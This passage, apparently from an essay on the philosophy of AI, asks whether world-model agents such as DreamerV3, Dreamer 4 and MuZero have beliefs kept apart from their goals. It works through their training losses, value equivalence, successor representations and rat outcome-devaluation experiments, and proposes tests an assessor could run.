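The vector $h_t$ is the agent's memory, which the function $f_\phi$ computes from the previous memory, code and action. The code $z_t$ is the encoder's summary of the new image, given that memory. The dynamics predictor predicts this code from the memory alone. The last three parts predict the image itself, the reward, and whether the run continues (1 for yes, 0 for no). Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state $s_t$, the agent's summary of its situation.

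At the fork in the maze, the encoder turns the view into a code. To imagine a left turn, the program feeds the latent state and the action "left" into $f_\phi$, and the dynamics predictor predicts a code for L. Repeating this with "forward" should then give a predicted reward of 10 and a continue signal of 0. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images from a maze and the full list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames without seeing any of them.

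Three errors drive the world model's training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, is large when the model gave a low probability to the image, reward or continue signal that actually occurred. The dynamics error compares what the model expected with what it found:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid x_t, h_t)) \,\|\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\big]\big)$$

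KL measures how far the predictor's distribution over codes is from the encoder's. "Stop-gradient", written sg, holds the encoder's side fixed, so training on this error changes only the predictor. The maximum stops the error from affecting training once the KL falls below 1. The representation error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, has the same form but holds the prediction fixed and trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

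The weighting is relevant to belief because a belief should change when it conflicts with what the believer sees. When the two conflict in Dreamer, training mostly changes the prediction. It also adjusts the agent's representation of what it sees to fit the prediction, but with a tenth of the weight.

The actor and critic learn from imagined runs. Starting from latent states based on past observations, the world model and the actor together generate trajectories with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. The two networks are

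$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad v_\psi(R_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with weights $\theta$, and $v_\psi$ is the critic's distribution over the return $R_t$, with weights $\psi$. The critic's estimates stand in for rewards beyond the horizon. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to a better return than the critic estimated.

Dreamer 4 changes the design considerably. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replace the recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which looks back over a stretch of recent frames and actions. A separate network first compresses each video frame into a list of numbers. The transformer then learns to recover these lists from noisy versions:

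$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau z_1, \qquad \hat{z}_1 = f_\theta(\tilde{z}, \tau, d, a)$$

Here $z_1$ is the true sequence of compressed frames, $z_0$ is random noise, and $\tilde{z}$ is a mixture of the two. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the true sequence remains in the mixture. The actions are $a$, and the size of each noise-removal step is $d$. The transformer $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, outputs $\hat{z}_1$, its estimate of the true sequence. To predict a new frame, the program puts pure noise in its place and removes the noise in four steps, using the earlier frames and the actions.

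Training has three phases. In the Minecraft experiments, the world model first learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Hafner and colleagues then added an input naming the current task and outputs for actions and rewards, and trained the network further. Finally, the policy improved through practice inside the model while the transformer's weights stayed fixed. The agent never played the real game during training, but in 1,000 test games of an hour each, it obtained diamonds in 0.7% and an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine them, in 29%.

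The part of Dreamer 4's transformer that handles the task receives information from all the other parts but sends none back. Within a run, the task can therefore influence the predictions only through the agent's actions. Dreamer 4 also has no lasting latent state. The transformer computes its summary of the situation from the last 9.6 seconds of play, so the summary omits a chest that the agent passed half a minute ago unless something in those 9.6 seconds indicates that the chest is there. DreamerV3's memory vector could in principle retain the chest for a whole run, much as a scrub jay can remember for hours where it hid its food.

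### MuZero

MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a superhuman level without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its design, which uses three functions. The letters $h$ and $f$ mean different things here than in Dreamer.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Representation:}\quad & s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t)\\
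\text{Dynamics:}\quad & r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)\\
\text{Prediction:}\quad & \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)
\end{aligned}
$$

The observations so far are $o_1$ to $o_t$, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps: $s^0$ is the current latent state, and $s^k$ is the latent state after $k$ imagined actions. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action $a^k$, and returns a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next latent state. The prediction function takes any latent state and returns a probability for each possible next action, $\mathbf{p}^k$, and an estimate of the value, $v^k$.

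At every move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from $s^0$ and follows a branch, favouring moves that have scored well so far, that the policy network rates highly, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches an untried move, the dynamics function adds a new state to the tree and the prediction function evaluates it. MuZero then passes the result back up the branch and updates the average score of every move on it. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks a move with probability proportional to how often the simulations took it.

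In the maze, a simulated left turn leads to a state with a value of about 10, which counts as 9 at the fork. A simulated right turn yields 3.6. Later simulations therefore mostly go left, and so does the agent.

Training adjusts all three functions to reduce a single loss:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ l^r(r_t^k, u_{t+k}) + l^v(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) + l^p(\mathbf{p}_t^k, \pi_{t+k}) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

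The terms $l^r$, $l^v$ and $l^p$ measure errors in the predicted reward, value and policy over $K = 5$ imagined steps. Their targets are the reward the agent received ($u$), the return it went on to get, partly estimated in long games ($z$), and the move probabilities the search produced ($\pi$). The last term, with a constant $c$, discourages large weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that search improves the training targets, and training improves later searches. Unlike Dreamer's loss, this one has no term for predicting what the agent will observe.

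### An inventory of candidates

The parts of the two agents differ both in what they hold and in whether the agent needs them to choose an action.

| Part | What it holds | Closest counterpart | Does DreamerV3 use it to choose? | Does MuZero use it to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state | The present situation | Beliefs about particular things | Yes | Yes |
| Weights that predict the next state | What follows from which action | General beliefs | No | Yes |
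| Stored experience | Past observations, actions and rewards | Written records | No | No |
| Reward predictor | Which situations pay | Desires | No | Yes |
| Value network | Expected return | Preferences | No | Yes |
| Policy network | Which action to take | Habits | Yes | Yes, to guide the search |

The latent state is the best candidate for beliefs about particular matters, such as that the agent is at the fork or that the door ahead is open. Each belief would be some feature of the latent vector, not the whole vector. Researchers might find such a feature with a probe, a small classifier that they train to detect something about the world from the agent's internal activity. They could also use Dreamer's decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. But the actor never uses the decoder, so an image with a chest in it shows only that the state carries information about the chest,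 which the policy may ignore.

An assessor also has to distinguish real situations from imagined ones. When Dreamer imagines arriving at L, the resulting latent state has the same format as the one it would have at L, and the same networks process it. But imagining being at L is different from believing one is there. The agent uses the two states differently, since only the one based on current observations leads directly to an action in the world. Functionalists would distinguish believing from supposing in the same way.

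General beliefs, such as that turning left leads to L, would have to be in the world model's weights, where they have no entry of their own. An assessor can only give the model a state and an action and examine what it predicts. This alone doesn't rule out belief, since people also believe many things that they aren't thinking about. But correct predictions could come from a single general rule or from many separate associations, and the predictions may not show which.

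The predictions show how much the model captures. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside Dreamer 4's simulated Minecraft, with tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. However, items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Stored experience is a weak candidate for belief in these agents, although it resembles memory. DreamerV3 and MuZero train on records of earlier runs but don't consult them when acting, so deleting the records after training wouldn't change their behavior. Dreamer 4 learns mostly from recordings of other players rather than from its own experience.

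The policy network as a whole is too closely tied to action to count as a belief. Its output specifies what to do in a given situation, much like the hen's food call. The value network determines how good a situation is, which is the role of a motivational state, though it doesn't specify a particular action. The reward predictor is harder to classify because, like the entry for food in the maze table, it records a fact but also determines what the agent pursues.

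A policy network may still contain information about the world. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model, and researchers have found signs of planning inside agents classed as model-free. An assessor should therefore set aside the policy's output but still examine its inner layers.

### Using a model to act and using it to train

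Both agents count as model-based, but the table's last two columns show a difference in how they plan. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, distinguish decision-time planning, which uses the model to select actions, from background planning, which uses it to improve a policy. MuZero does both, while standard Dreamer does only background planning. Hafner and colleagues state that Dreamer selects actions "without lookahead planning".

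Suppose an engineer changes both agents' models after training so that, at the fork, they predict R after a left turn and L after a right turn. MuZero's simulations would score a left turn at 3.6 and a right turn at 9. With enough simulations to overcome its policy network's existing bias toward left, MuZero would turn right. DreamerV3 would keep turning left, because its actor doesn't use the altered prediction when choosing a turn. It would turn right only after its actor was trained further in the altered model.

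The claim that the model's information guides action is therefore ambiguous for Dreamer. The sequence model and encoder supply the latent state that the actor takes as input, so information about the present situation guides every action. But information about what leads to what guides the training of the policy, which is finished by the time the agent acts. If a trained Dreamer with fixed weights behaves flexibly, that is because of its latent state and policy. Its ability to predict would not explain the behaviour in the way that someone's belief about a route explains why they turn left.

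People, too, can work out a route once and then follow it by habit, but a person who finds the road closed can use what they know about the area to choose another way on the spot. Dreamer can do something like this only if it keeps learning. DreamerV3 normally does so while it interacts with its environment, so its predictions continue to shape its behaviour, but over many rounds of training rather than within a single decision. An assessor should say whether the verdict applies to the agent as it learns or to a copy that has stopped learning.

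In Dreamer 4, the transformer that predicts the next frame also computes the policy's input, so what the network learned by predicting can affect the agent's actions even though the agent doesn't run predictions to choose them. Hafner and colleagues found evidence of this effect when they trained policies to imitate human players. Policies that started from the world model did better than those that started from Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, or from scratch. This shows that what the world model learned is useful to the policy, but not which parts of it the policy uses.

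MuZero can often act well without consulting its model. Hamrick and colleagues removed its search at different stages of training and testing on eight tasks, and scored the results from 0% (a random policy) to 100% (the full agent). A version that looked only one step ahead in training, and never searched to choose a move, reached a median of 46.7%. A version that used full search throughout training but none at test time reached 90.3%. Search at test time was crucial in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum). Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero played Atari well when it chose moves from the policy network alone, but in Go it benefited from searches a hundred times longer than those it had trained with.

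Even when MuZero searches, the model's predictions don't determine the move by themselves. Hamrick and colleagues replaced its selective search with one that tried every action in turn and relied on the value estimates. Performance collapsed, even when the real game simulator supplied the predictions. The value network had apparently learned little about moves the policy rarely makes. An assessor who wants to show that MuZero acts on what its model predicts should therefore use tasks like Go, and alter the predictions while keeping the policy and value networks unchanged.

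A strong agent can also have a weak world model, as the title of *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) indicates. In some recent projects, the world model is separate from the agent. Google DeepMind has trained its agent SIMA 2 inside Genie 3, a system that generates worlds to explore, according to Tech Times' *DeepMind World Models Train Robots in Imagined Worlds* (2026). Genie's predictions could hardly be SIMA's beliefs, just as a flight simulator's program isn't part of a pilot's beliefs. By contrast, Embo (2026), a robotics company whose team includes developers of Dreamer, plans a single model that practises in imagined scenarios, which would keep prediction and action in one system.

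### What forward models represent

An informational state has to carry information about something. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) argues that forward models, which predict the results of actions, are representations. Radical enactivists, philosophers who hold that an organism can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it, disagree. Rusanen and colleagues reply that an agent in a changing world can't rely only on actions that have worked before. A reinforcement learning planner can estimate the results of actions it has never tried by using internal states that stand in for situations that don't yet exist. Nothing in the present environment could trigger such states the way a small dark dot triggers a frog's "fly detector".

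The argument works well for MuZero's search, where imagined states stand in for future ones while the agent decides. But Rusanen and colleagues' account of what these states represent makes them less like beliefs. They hold that forward models represent the algorithm's "synthetic environment", the set of states and rewards in its formal description, rather than the physical world. They measure success by how much reward the agent gets, not by whether the representation is accurate. They also count value estimates as representations, so a representation in their sense is not necessarily an informational state.

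Rusanen and colleagues base their case against accuracy partly on MuZero, whose designers did not require the latent state to match the true state of the environment. The case is less convincing for Dreamer. DreamerV3's training penalises errors in predicting images whether or not they reduce reward, and Dreamer 4's world model learns from video before it is given any task. Rusanen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some systems learn by predicting observations, but they don't say how this affects their conclusion. The purpose of a whole system also doesn't settle the purpose of each part. For example, even if evolution shaped animals to reproduce, an animal's memory of where it hid its food can still be accurate or inaccurate.

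Rusanen and colleagues also argue that even if the synthetic environment represents the real one, a forward model of the synthetic environment doesn't necessarily represent the real one, because representation doesn't pass along a chain. But sometimes it does. For example, a photograph of a map of Paris can still show someone the way to the Louvre. For an agent that acts in a video game, the chain is also very short, since the game's program is the world it acts in. Whether a robot's model represents the room or only a formal stand-in for it would depend on what the robot's sensors and training connect the model to.

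## Testing whether information is separate from motivation

An assessor can easily check whether an agent's information is separate from its motivation if the designer wrote the agent's model as a table. This is harder with a neural network, because training may never have required it to keep facts and rewards apart. The assessor therefore has to work out what training required of the model, then change the reward and observe what the agent does.

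### What training asks of the model

The usual way to train a world model is to penalise it for predicting the wrong next state or observation. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with a small network does better to model only what makes a difference to its planning. They define this with the Bellman operator, which carries out one round of the value calculation from the maze:

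$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

Here $v$ is any function that gives each state a number, $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ picks in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The operator replaces each state's number with the immediate reward plus the discounted old number of the next state. Applying it repeatedly makes any starting numbers converge to the policy's true values.

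Now take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. Two models are value equivalent with respect to these sets if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in them:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The tilde marks the operator computed with the second model's predictions. A planner that uses only these policies and functions will get the same results with either model, even if the models predict different next states for the same action.

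Suppose that food and water in the maze both give a reward of 10, so that each turn at the fork is worth 9. A faulty model in which both turns lead to L also gives 9 for each turn. It gives the correct update for every policy and every function that assigns L and R the same number, and a planner that starts with all its numbers at 0 will only produce functions of this kind in this maze. The agent would collect as much reward as possible even though its model is wrong about where turning right leads.

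Then the agent's needs change, and only water has value. Turning right is now worth 9 and turning left is worth 0. The faulty model still predicts that both turns lead to L and then to the food, so it values each at 0, and the agent can only guess. Correcting the reward for food doesn't help, because the model still doesn't represent the right turn as leading somewhere else. While the two rewards were equal, nothing in training distinguished this model from an accurate one.

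The mathematics also suggests a remedy. Adding a single function that gives L and R different numbers is enough to rule the faulty model out. As Grimm and colleagues prove, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions join the two sets, until only a perfect model remains. If there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, and the rewards are known, then $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible transition models whose dimension is at most

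$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

"Independent" means roughly that no policy or function in the set is a mixture of the others. The bound reaches 0 when there are as many independent policies as actions and as many independent functions as states. An agent that has pursued many goals has probably had to learn more of the true layout than an agent that has pursued one, because different goals give states different values. An assessor should therefore check how varied an agent's rewards were in training.

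Engineers have a reason to accept the narrower, value-equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues trained both kinds of model on data from random behaviour in three small tasks, then used each model to plan a policy. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. But the researchers tested each policy only on the task it was made for, so the comparison couldn't show how a later change in reward would affect performance.

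MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. Its loss penalises errors in reward, value and policy, and in the maze with equal rewards, L and R have the same reward, value and best move. The loss would therefore allow the network to represent L and R as the same place, though it might still represent them differently because they look different. Grimm and colleagues also point out that MuZero is the only one of the five methods they compare that learns from both many policies and many functions. They suggest this may be enough to cover roughly what planning in complex environments requires.

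### What MuZero's model gets right

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether it is enough in practice. They trained MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then had the learned model predict the total discounted reward of a sequence of actions, and compared the prediction with what the real environment paid:

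$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\;\right|$$

where $r$ is the real reward, $u$ is the predicted reward, and $h$ is the number of steps.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Steps the model looked ahead in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the action sequences compared | 8 | 4 | 4 |
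| Search with the learned model but no guidance from the policy network | Partly worked | Failed | Failed |

When the model evaluated the agent's own policy, its errors were close to zero over a few steps and grew with every further step. He and colleagues conclude that the model isn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that supplied its training data. They then tested every action sequence of a fixed length and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

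These errors limited what the agents could work out by planning. He and colleagues removed the value network from the search, so that the agent had to rely on its model's predictions, and then also removed the policy network's guidance about which moves to try. This free search found good moves with a perfect model, but with the learned model it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. When they restored the guidance, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The guidance seems to help partly because it keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller in guided searches than in free ones.

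This is some evidence against decoupling, but it isn't decisive. A new goal usually calls for actions that were unlikely under the old one, and MuZero's model is least reliable about those actions. But He and colleagues never changed the reward. They also measured only predicted rewards, so their results can't show whether the latent states still held information about where the unlikely actions led. And an agent can know little about some actions without the knowledge it does have being tied to its goal. Someone who drives only to work knows that road best, but their beliefs about it would still be useful for other errands.

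He and colleagues warn against extending their results to agents with additional training signals. They suggest that a loss for reconstructing observations, as in Dreamer, might help a model generalise when data are scarce. In the maze with equal rewards, such a loss would penalise a model that failed to distinguish L from R whenever the two places looked different, regardless of their rewards.

### Changing what a reward is worth

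Psychologists had to separate knowledge from motivation in rats without being able to observe either directly. According to the dominant theories for much of the early twentieth century, reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. On that view, a rat that finds no reward in a maze should learn nothing useful about it.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with three groups of rats. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. Once the food appeared, the third group's errors fell quickly to about the first group's level. The rats had apparently been learning the maze without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning. A Q-learning agent couldn't do this. If its estimates all start at 0 and it gets no rewards, its temporal-difference error is always 0, so its table would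 be unchanged after ten days.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a related result that bears more directly on motivation. Experimenters trained thirsty rats to press a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. None of the rats lacked salt at the time. The experimenters later deprived them of salt and let them press the lever when it no longer delivered any liquid. The rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than those that had worked for water. They had learned that their drink was salty before that fact was of any use to them.

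Tolman explained such learning by proposing that the rats formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. Many philosophers and psychologists read his 1948 paper on these maps as a break with behaviourism, though Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading distorts the paper. Whichever reading is right, the experiments show only that the rats stored something without reward, which may or may not have been a map.

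Outcome devaluation experiments take away a reward, whereas latent learning experiments add one. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and also received a second food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the other food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), they did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after the food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food arrived.

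The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group. No food came during the test, so the rats couldn't discover that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because later tests confirmed that the control rats had an aversion of comparable strength.

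Later experiments complicate these findings in a way that is useful for testing machines. Balleine and Dickinson had found that after a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing for sucrose as before unless they tasted it again. Robert Rescorla then found that rats responded less even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues tested whether the difference depended on how close each action was to the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, one on a lever and one on a chain, and rewarded the sequence with sucrose in a single session. Half of the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterward. The rest received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sucrose.

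The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action about as often. In another experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately, and half of them tasted sucrose again before the test. The rats that tasted it again also performed the first action less often. They had not repeated the sequence since the illness, so they could hardly have relearned the value of its first step from its results.

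An animal can therefore know what its action leads to and still not change its behaviour, because it hasn't yet learned that the outcome has become worse. The same could be true of a machine. Before concluding that an agent's information is tied to its old goal, an assessor should make sure that the agent has experienced the spoiled food. The assessor should also test the choice at the fork as well as the last step before the food, because simpler processes may be enough to change behaviour at that last step.

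The amount of training also matters. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with long practice on one action and one reward keep responding after the reward has lost its value. People do too. In one study, volunteers ate a food until they wanted no more of it. Those with little training then responded less for that food, while those with extensive training did not. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, fall into habits early, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part remain sensitive to the outcome even after long training. So the same animal has both habitual and outcome-sensitive control, and a long-trained rat that fails the test may still know what the lever does. An assessor who tests an agent only at the end of its training could miss information that the agent still has but no longer uses.

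### The same test in the maze

In the original maze, food has a value of 10 and water a value of 4. The model-based agent switches to turning right as soon as it finds out that the food has spoiled, because the value of turning left is then 0 and the value of turning right is 3.6.

The model-free agent, by contrast, still turns left after the experimenter places it at L, lets it step forward to the spoiled food and returns it to the fork. Its estimate for going forward at L has fallen to 0, but its estimate for turning left is still 9 because it hasn't made that turn since the change. If it corrects its estimates by the full error, one more trip to the left lowers the 9 to 0. If it corrects by half the error and has to find out about the food by itself, its estimate for turning left after each successive trip is 9, 6.75, 4.5 and about 2.8, so it makes four useless trips before it turns right.

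Neither MuZero nor Dreamer has an entry for food that an assessor could set to 0. MuZero's dynamics function produces the next latent state and the reward together, so the assessor would have to retrain the part that produces the reward while keeping the part that produces the states fixed. DreamerV3 has a separate reward predictor, which is easier to replace. Its actor would still turn left at first, because it doesn't use the model to plan when it acts, but it could learn to turn right by training on experience simulated by the model. For both agents, the assessor would report how much new experience of the real maze the agent needs before it turns right. If it needs none beyond encountering the spoiled food, then it already had the information about the turns, and that information didn't depend on the old reward.

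Passing the devaluation test would be evidence of goal-directed control. Patrick Butlin has argued that model-based agents act for reasons simply because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung replies that this is just goal-directed control, which isn't enough for acting for reasons. On Dung's view, an agent could pass the test and still lack beliefs, for instance because its information has too little structure or because it can't update that information on new evidence.

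### The successor representation

An agent can also pass this test without storing which place comes next. It can keep a successor representation, an idea of Peter Dayan's. For each place, the agent stores how often it expects to be in every other place later on, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition as

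$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}(s_t = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the policy that the agent follows. To get the value of a place, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each later place by the reward there and adds up the results.

In the maze, it is easiest to store the visits for each action, counting from the place that the action leads to.

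| Action | Visits to L | Visits to R | Visits to food | Visits to water | Value at first | Value when food is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at S | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right at S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Forward at L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Forward at R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

When the food spoils, the agent changes one reward, multiplies again and turns right. *Reward Bases* explains that once an agent has stored the visits, it can easily recompute its values after any change in the rewards. It doesn't have to search ahead. An agent that wandered through the maze without finding any reward would still fill in the visits, so it could show latent learning too. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning in this way.

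The agent fails after a different change. Suppose food is worth 10 again, but the experimenter swaps the food and the water. The experimenter then sets the agent down at L, where it steps forward and finds water, and at R, where it steps forward and finds food. The agent corrects the last two rows of its table but not the first two, because it hasn't made either turn at the fork since the swap. Back at S, it still expects 0.9 visits to food after turning left, so it turns left and gets the water.

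Given the same experience, the model-based agent changes the arrow from L to point to water and the arrow from R to point to food. It then calculates a value of 3.6 for turning left and 9 for turning right, and goes to the food. Each arrow covers one step, so the agent can correct one and reuse the rest. The successor representation adds up many steps in advance, so one change in the maze can make several of its entries wrong.

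Researchers have run a similar comparison on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, where either the rewards or the third images had changed places, depending on the condition. Afterward they chose between the two starting images, which they had not seen since the first phase. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues demonstrated that people have the difficulty with changed transitions that a successor representation predicts. Since these people had beliefs, an agent's difficulty with changed transitions can't by itself show that the agent has none.

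The swap also changes a fact, not a desire, so failing it doesn't clearly show that information and motivation are coupled. But the successor representation does have a weakness that concerns motivation, because the expected visits depend on the policy, which depends on what the agent has been pursuing.

Suppose R has a second exit, which leads to salt. The agent tries it once, gets no reward, and from then on always goes to the water. Its expected visits to salt after a right turn at the fork fall to 0. Later, only salt has value. At the fork, the agent computes a value of 0 for both turns, even though its entry for the second exit at R correctly records that it leads to salt. A model-based agent with the same experience would compute 9 for turning right. The agent with the successor representation has the relevant fact but can't use it at the fork, because its old goal determined what it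 stored there.

The experiment with thirsty rats doesn't show which kind of record animals keep, because the rats had regularly drunk the salt solution and a successor representation would have included it. To tell the two kinds of record apart, an assessor needs to give the agent a new goal that it could have reached in training but normally avoided or ignored.

### Agents that learn before they have a reward

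Besides changing a reward, engineers can withhold it until the agent has learned its model. The external reward then can't have shaped what the model stores, much as food couldn't have shaped what Tolman and Honzik's third group of rats learned in the ten days before they received any.

Such an agent still needs some way to choose where to go. Some agents, as He and colleagues note, generate their own reward from their model's errors or uncertainty, which leads them into parts of the environment that they can't yet predict. One such agent, Plan2Explore (2020), trains several networks to predict what comes next and plans to visit situations where the networks' predictions disagree. When a researcher later supplies a task, the agent can train a policy for it inside the world model it already has. In the maze, it would try both arms and all the exits because it couldn't predict them, and it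 would have no reason to skip the salt.

This separates the model from any particular task, but not from all motivation. An agent that seeks disagreement will learn most about whatever is hard for its networks to predict, and may spend little time on things that later prove important. Curiosity similarly influences what people know, and we don't conclude from this that they lack beliefs.

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, extend the successor representation. The agent learns two functions whose product approximates its expected future visits:

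$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The vector $z$ stands for a task, $\pi_z$ is the policy for that task, and $\rho(s')$ is how often the state $s'$ appears in the training data. The agent learns $F$ and $B$ for many values of $z$ without seeing any external reward. When a reward function $r$ arrives, the agent averages over its data to find the right task vector, then picks the action with the highest estimated value:

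$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big], \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} F(s,a',z)^\top z$$

Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the agent needs no further practice on the new task. It should help with the salt, since the agent stores expected visits for a whole family of policies, which can include one that goes to the salt. It doesn't help with the swap, because the expected visits still cover many steps ahead. If the agent saw the change only from L and R, its predictions at the fork would be out of date until it trained further.

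Dreamer 4 also learned to predict its world, Minecraft, before it had any task. But Hafner and colleagues then trained the network further with tasks and rewards, so its predictions could have shifted towards whatever mattered for those tasks. An assessor could test whether the further training had an effect by comparing the network's predictions from before and after, in situations that none of the tasks involve.

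### Do goals shape what an agent represents?

All these tests assume that knowledge of the world and preferences about it can be separated in principle. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question that assumption. Standard reinforcement learning begins with a set of states and then assigns rewards to them. They propose that an agent's goal determines which situations it treats as the same state. They draw on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. For someone who wants a drink of water, various objects count as cups because the person can drink from any of them.

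Their example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. If all you want is to get there, the routes are equivalent and you can treat them as one. If you also want a coffee on the way, you need to separate the routes that pass the café from those that don't. An earlier paper, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, gives the formal version. A goal $g$ ranks probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions are equivalent, written $A \sim_g B$, if each is at least as good as the other for that goal. The agent's states are then the groups of equivalent distributions:

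$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g$$

Here $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of all distributions over finite experiences. Amir and colleagues call the groups telic states, from the Greek for end or purpose. If the goal changes, so do the states. In the maze with equal rewards, an agent that wanted only to collect a reward of 10 would group the trip to the food with the trip to the water. Value equivalence also permits this merger. A designer sees grouping by goal as an efficient use of limited capacity, while Amir and colleagues think minds generally work this way.

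The evidence for the general claim is indirect. The 2023 paper analysed rats that sniffed an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. It fitted a goal to each rat's choices, and these goals put significantly more weight on large amounts and short delays than goals fitted to random choices. Preference between right and left showed no such difference. This shows that the method can recover plausible goals from behaviour, but not that the rats represented the task differently because of those goals, since a rat with a single fixed map and changing desires could have made the same choices.

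Brain recordings are more relevant to the claim. The 2025 paper cites findings that the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, gives extra weight to goal locations, and that grid cells, which help to track position, adapt to an animal's current goal. Other studies found information about value mixed with map-like information in the prefrontal cortex. If the brains of animals that have beliefs mix the two kinds of information, we shouldn't expect to find them in separate parts of an artificial network either. But a network can encode a place and its value in the same units and still use them separately, with later layers responding to either one alone. To find out whether a network does this, an assessor would have to change the value and see whether the information about the place remains.

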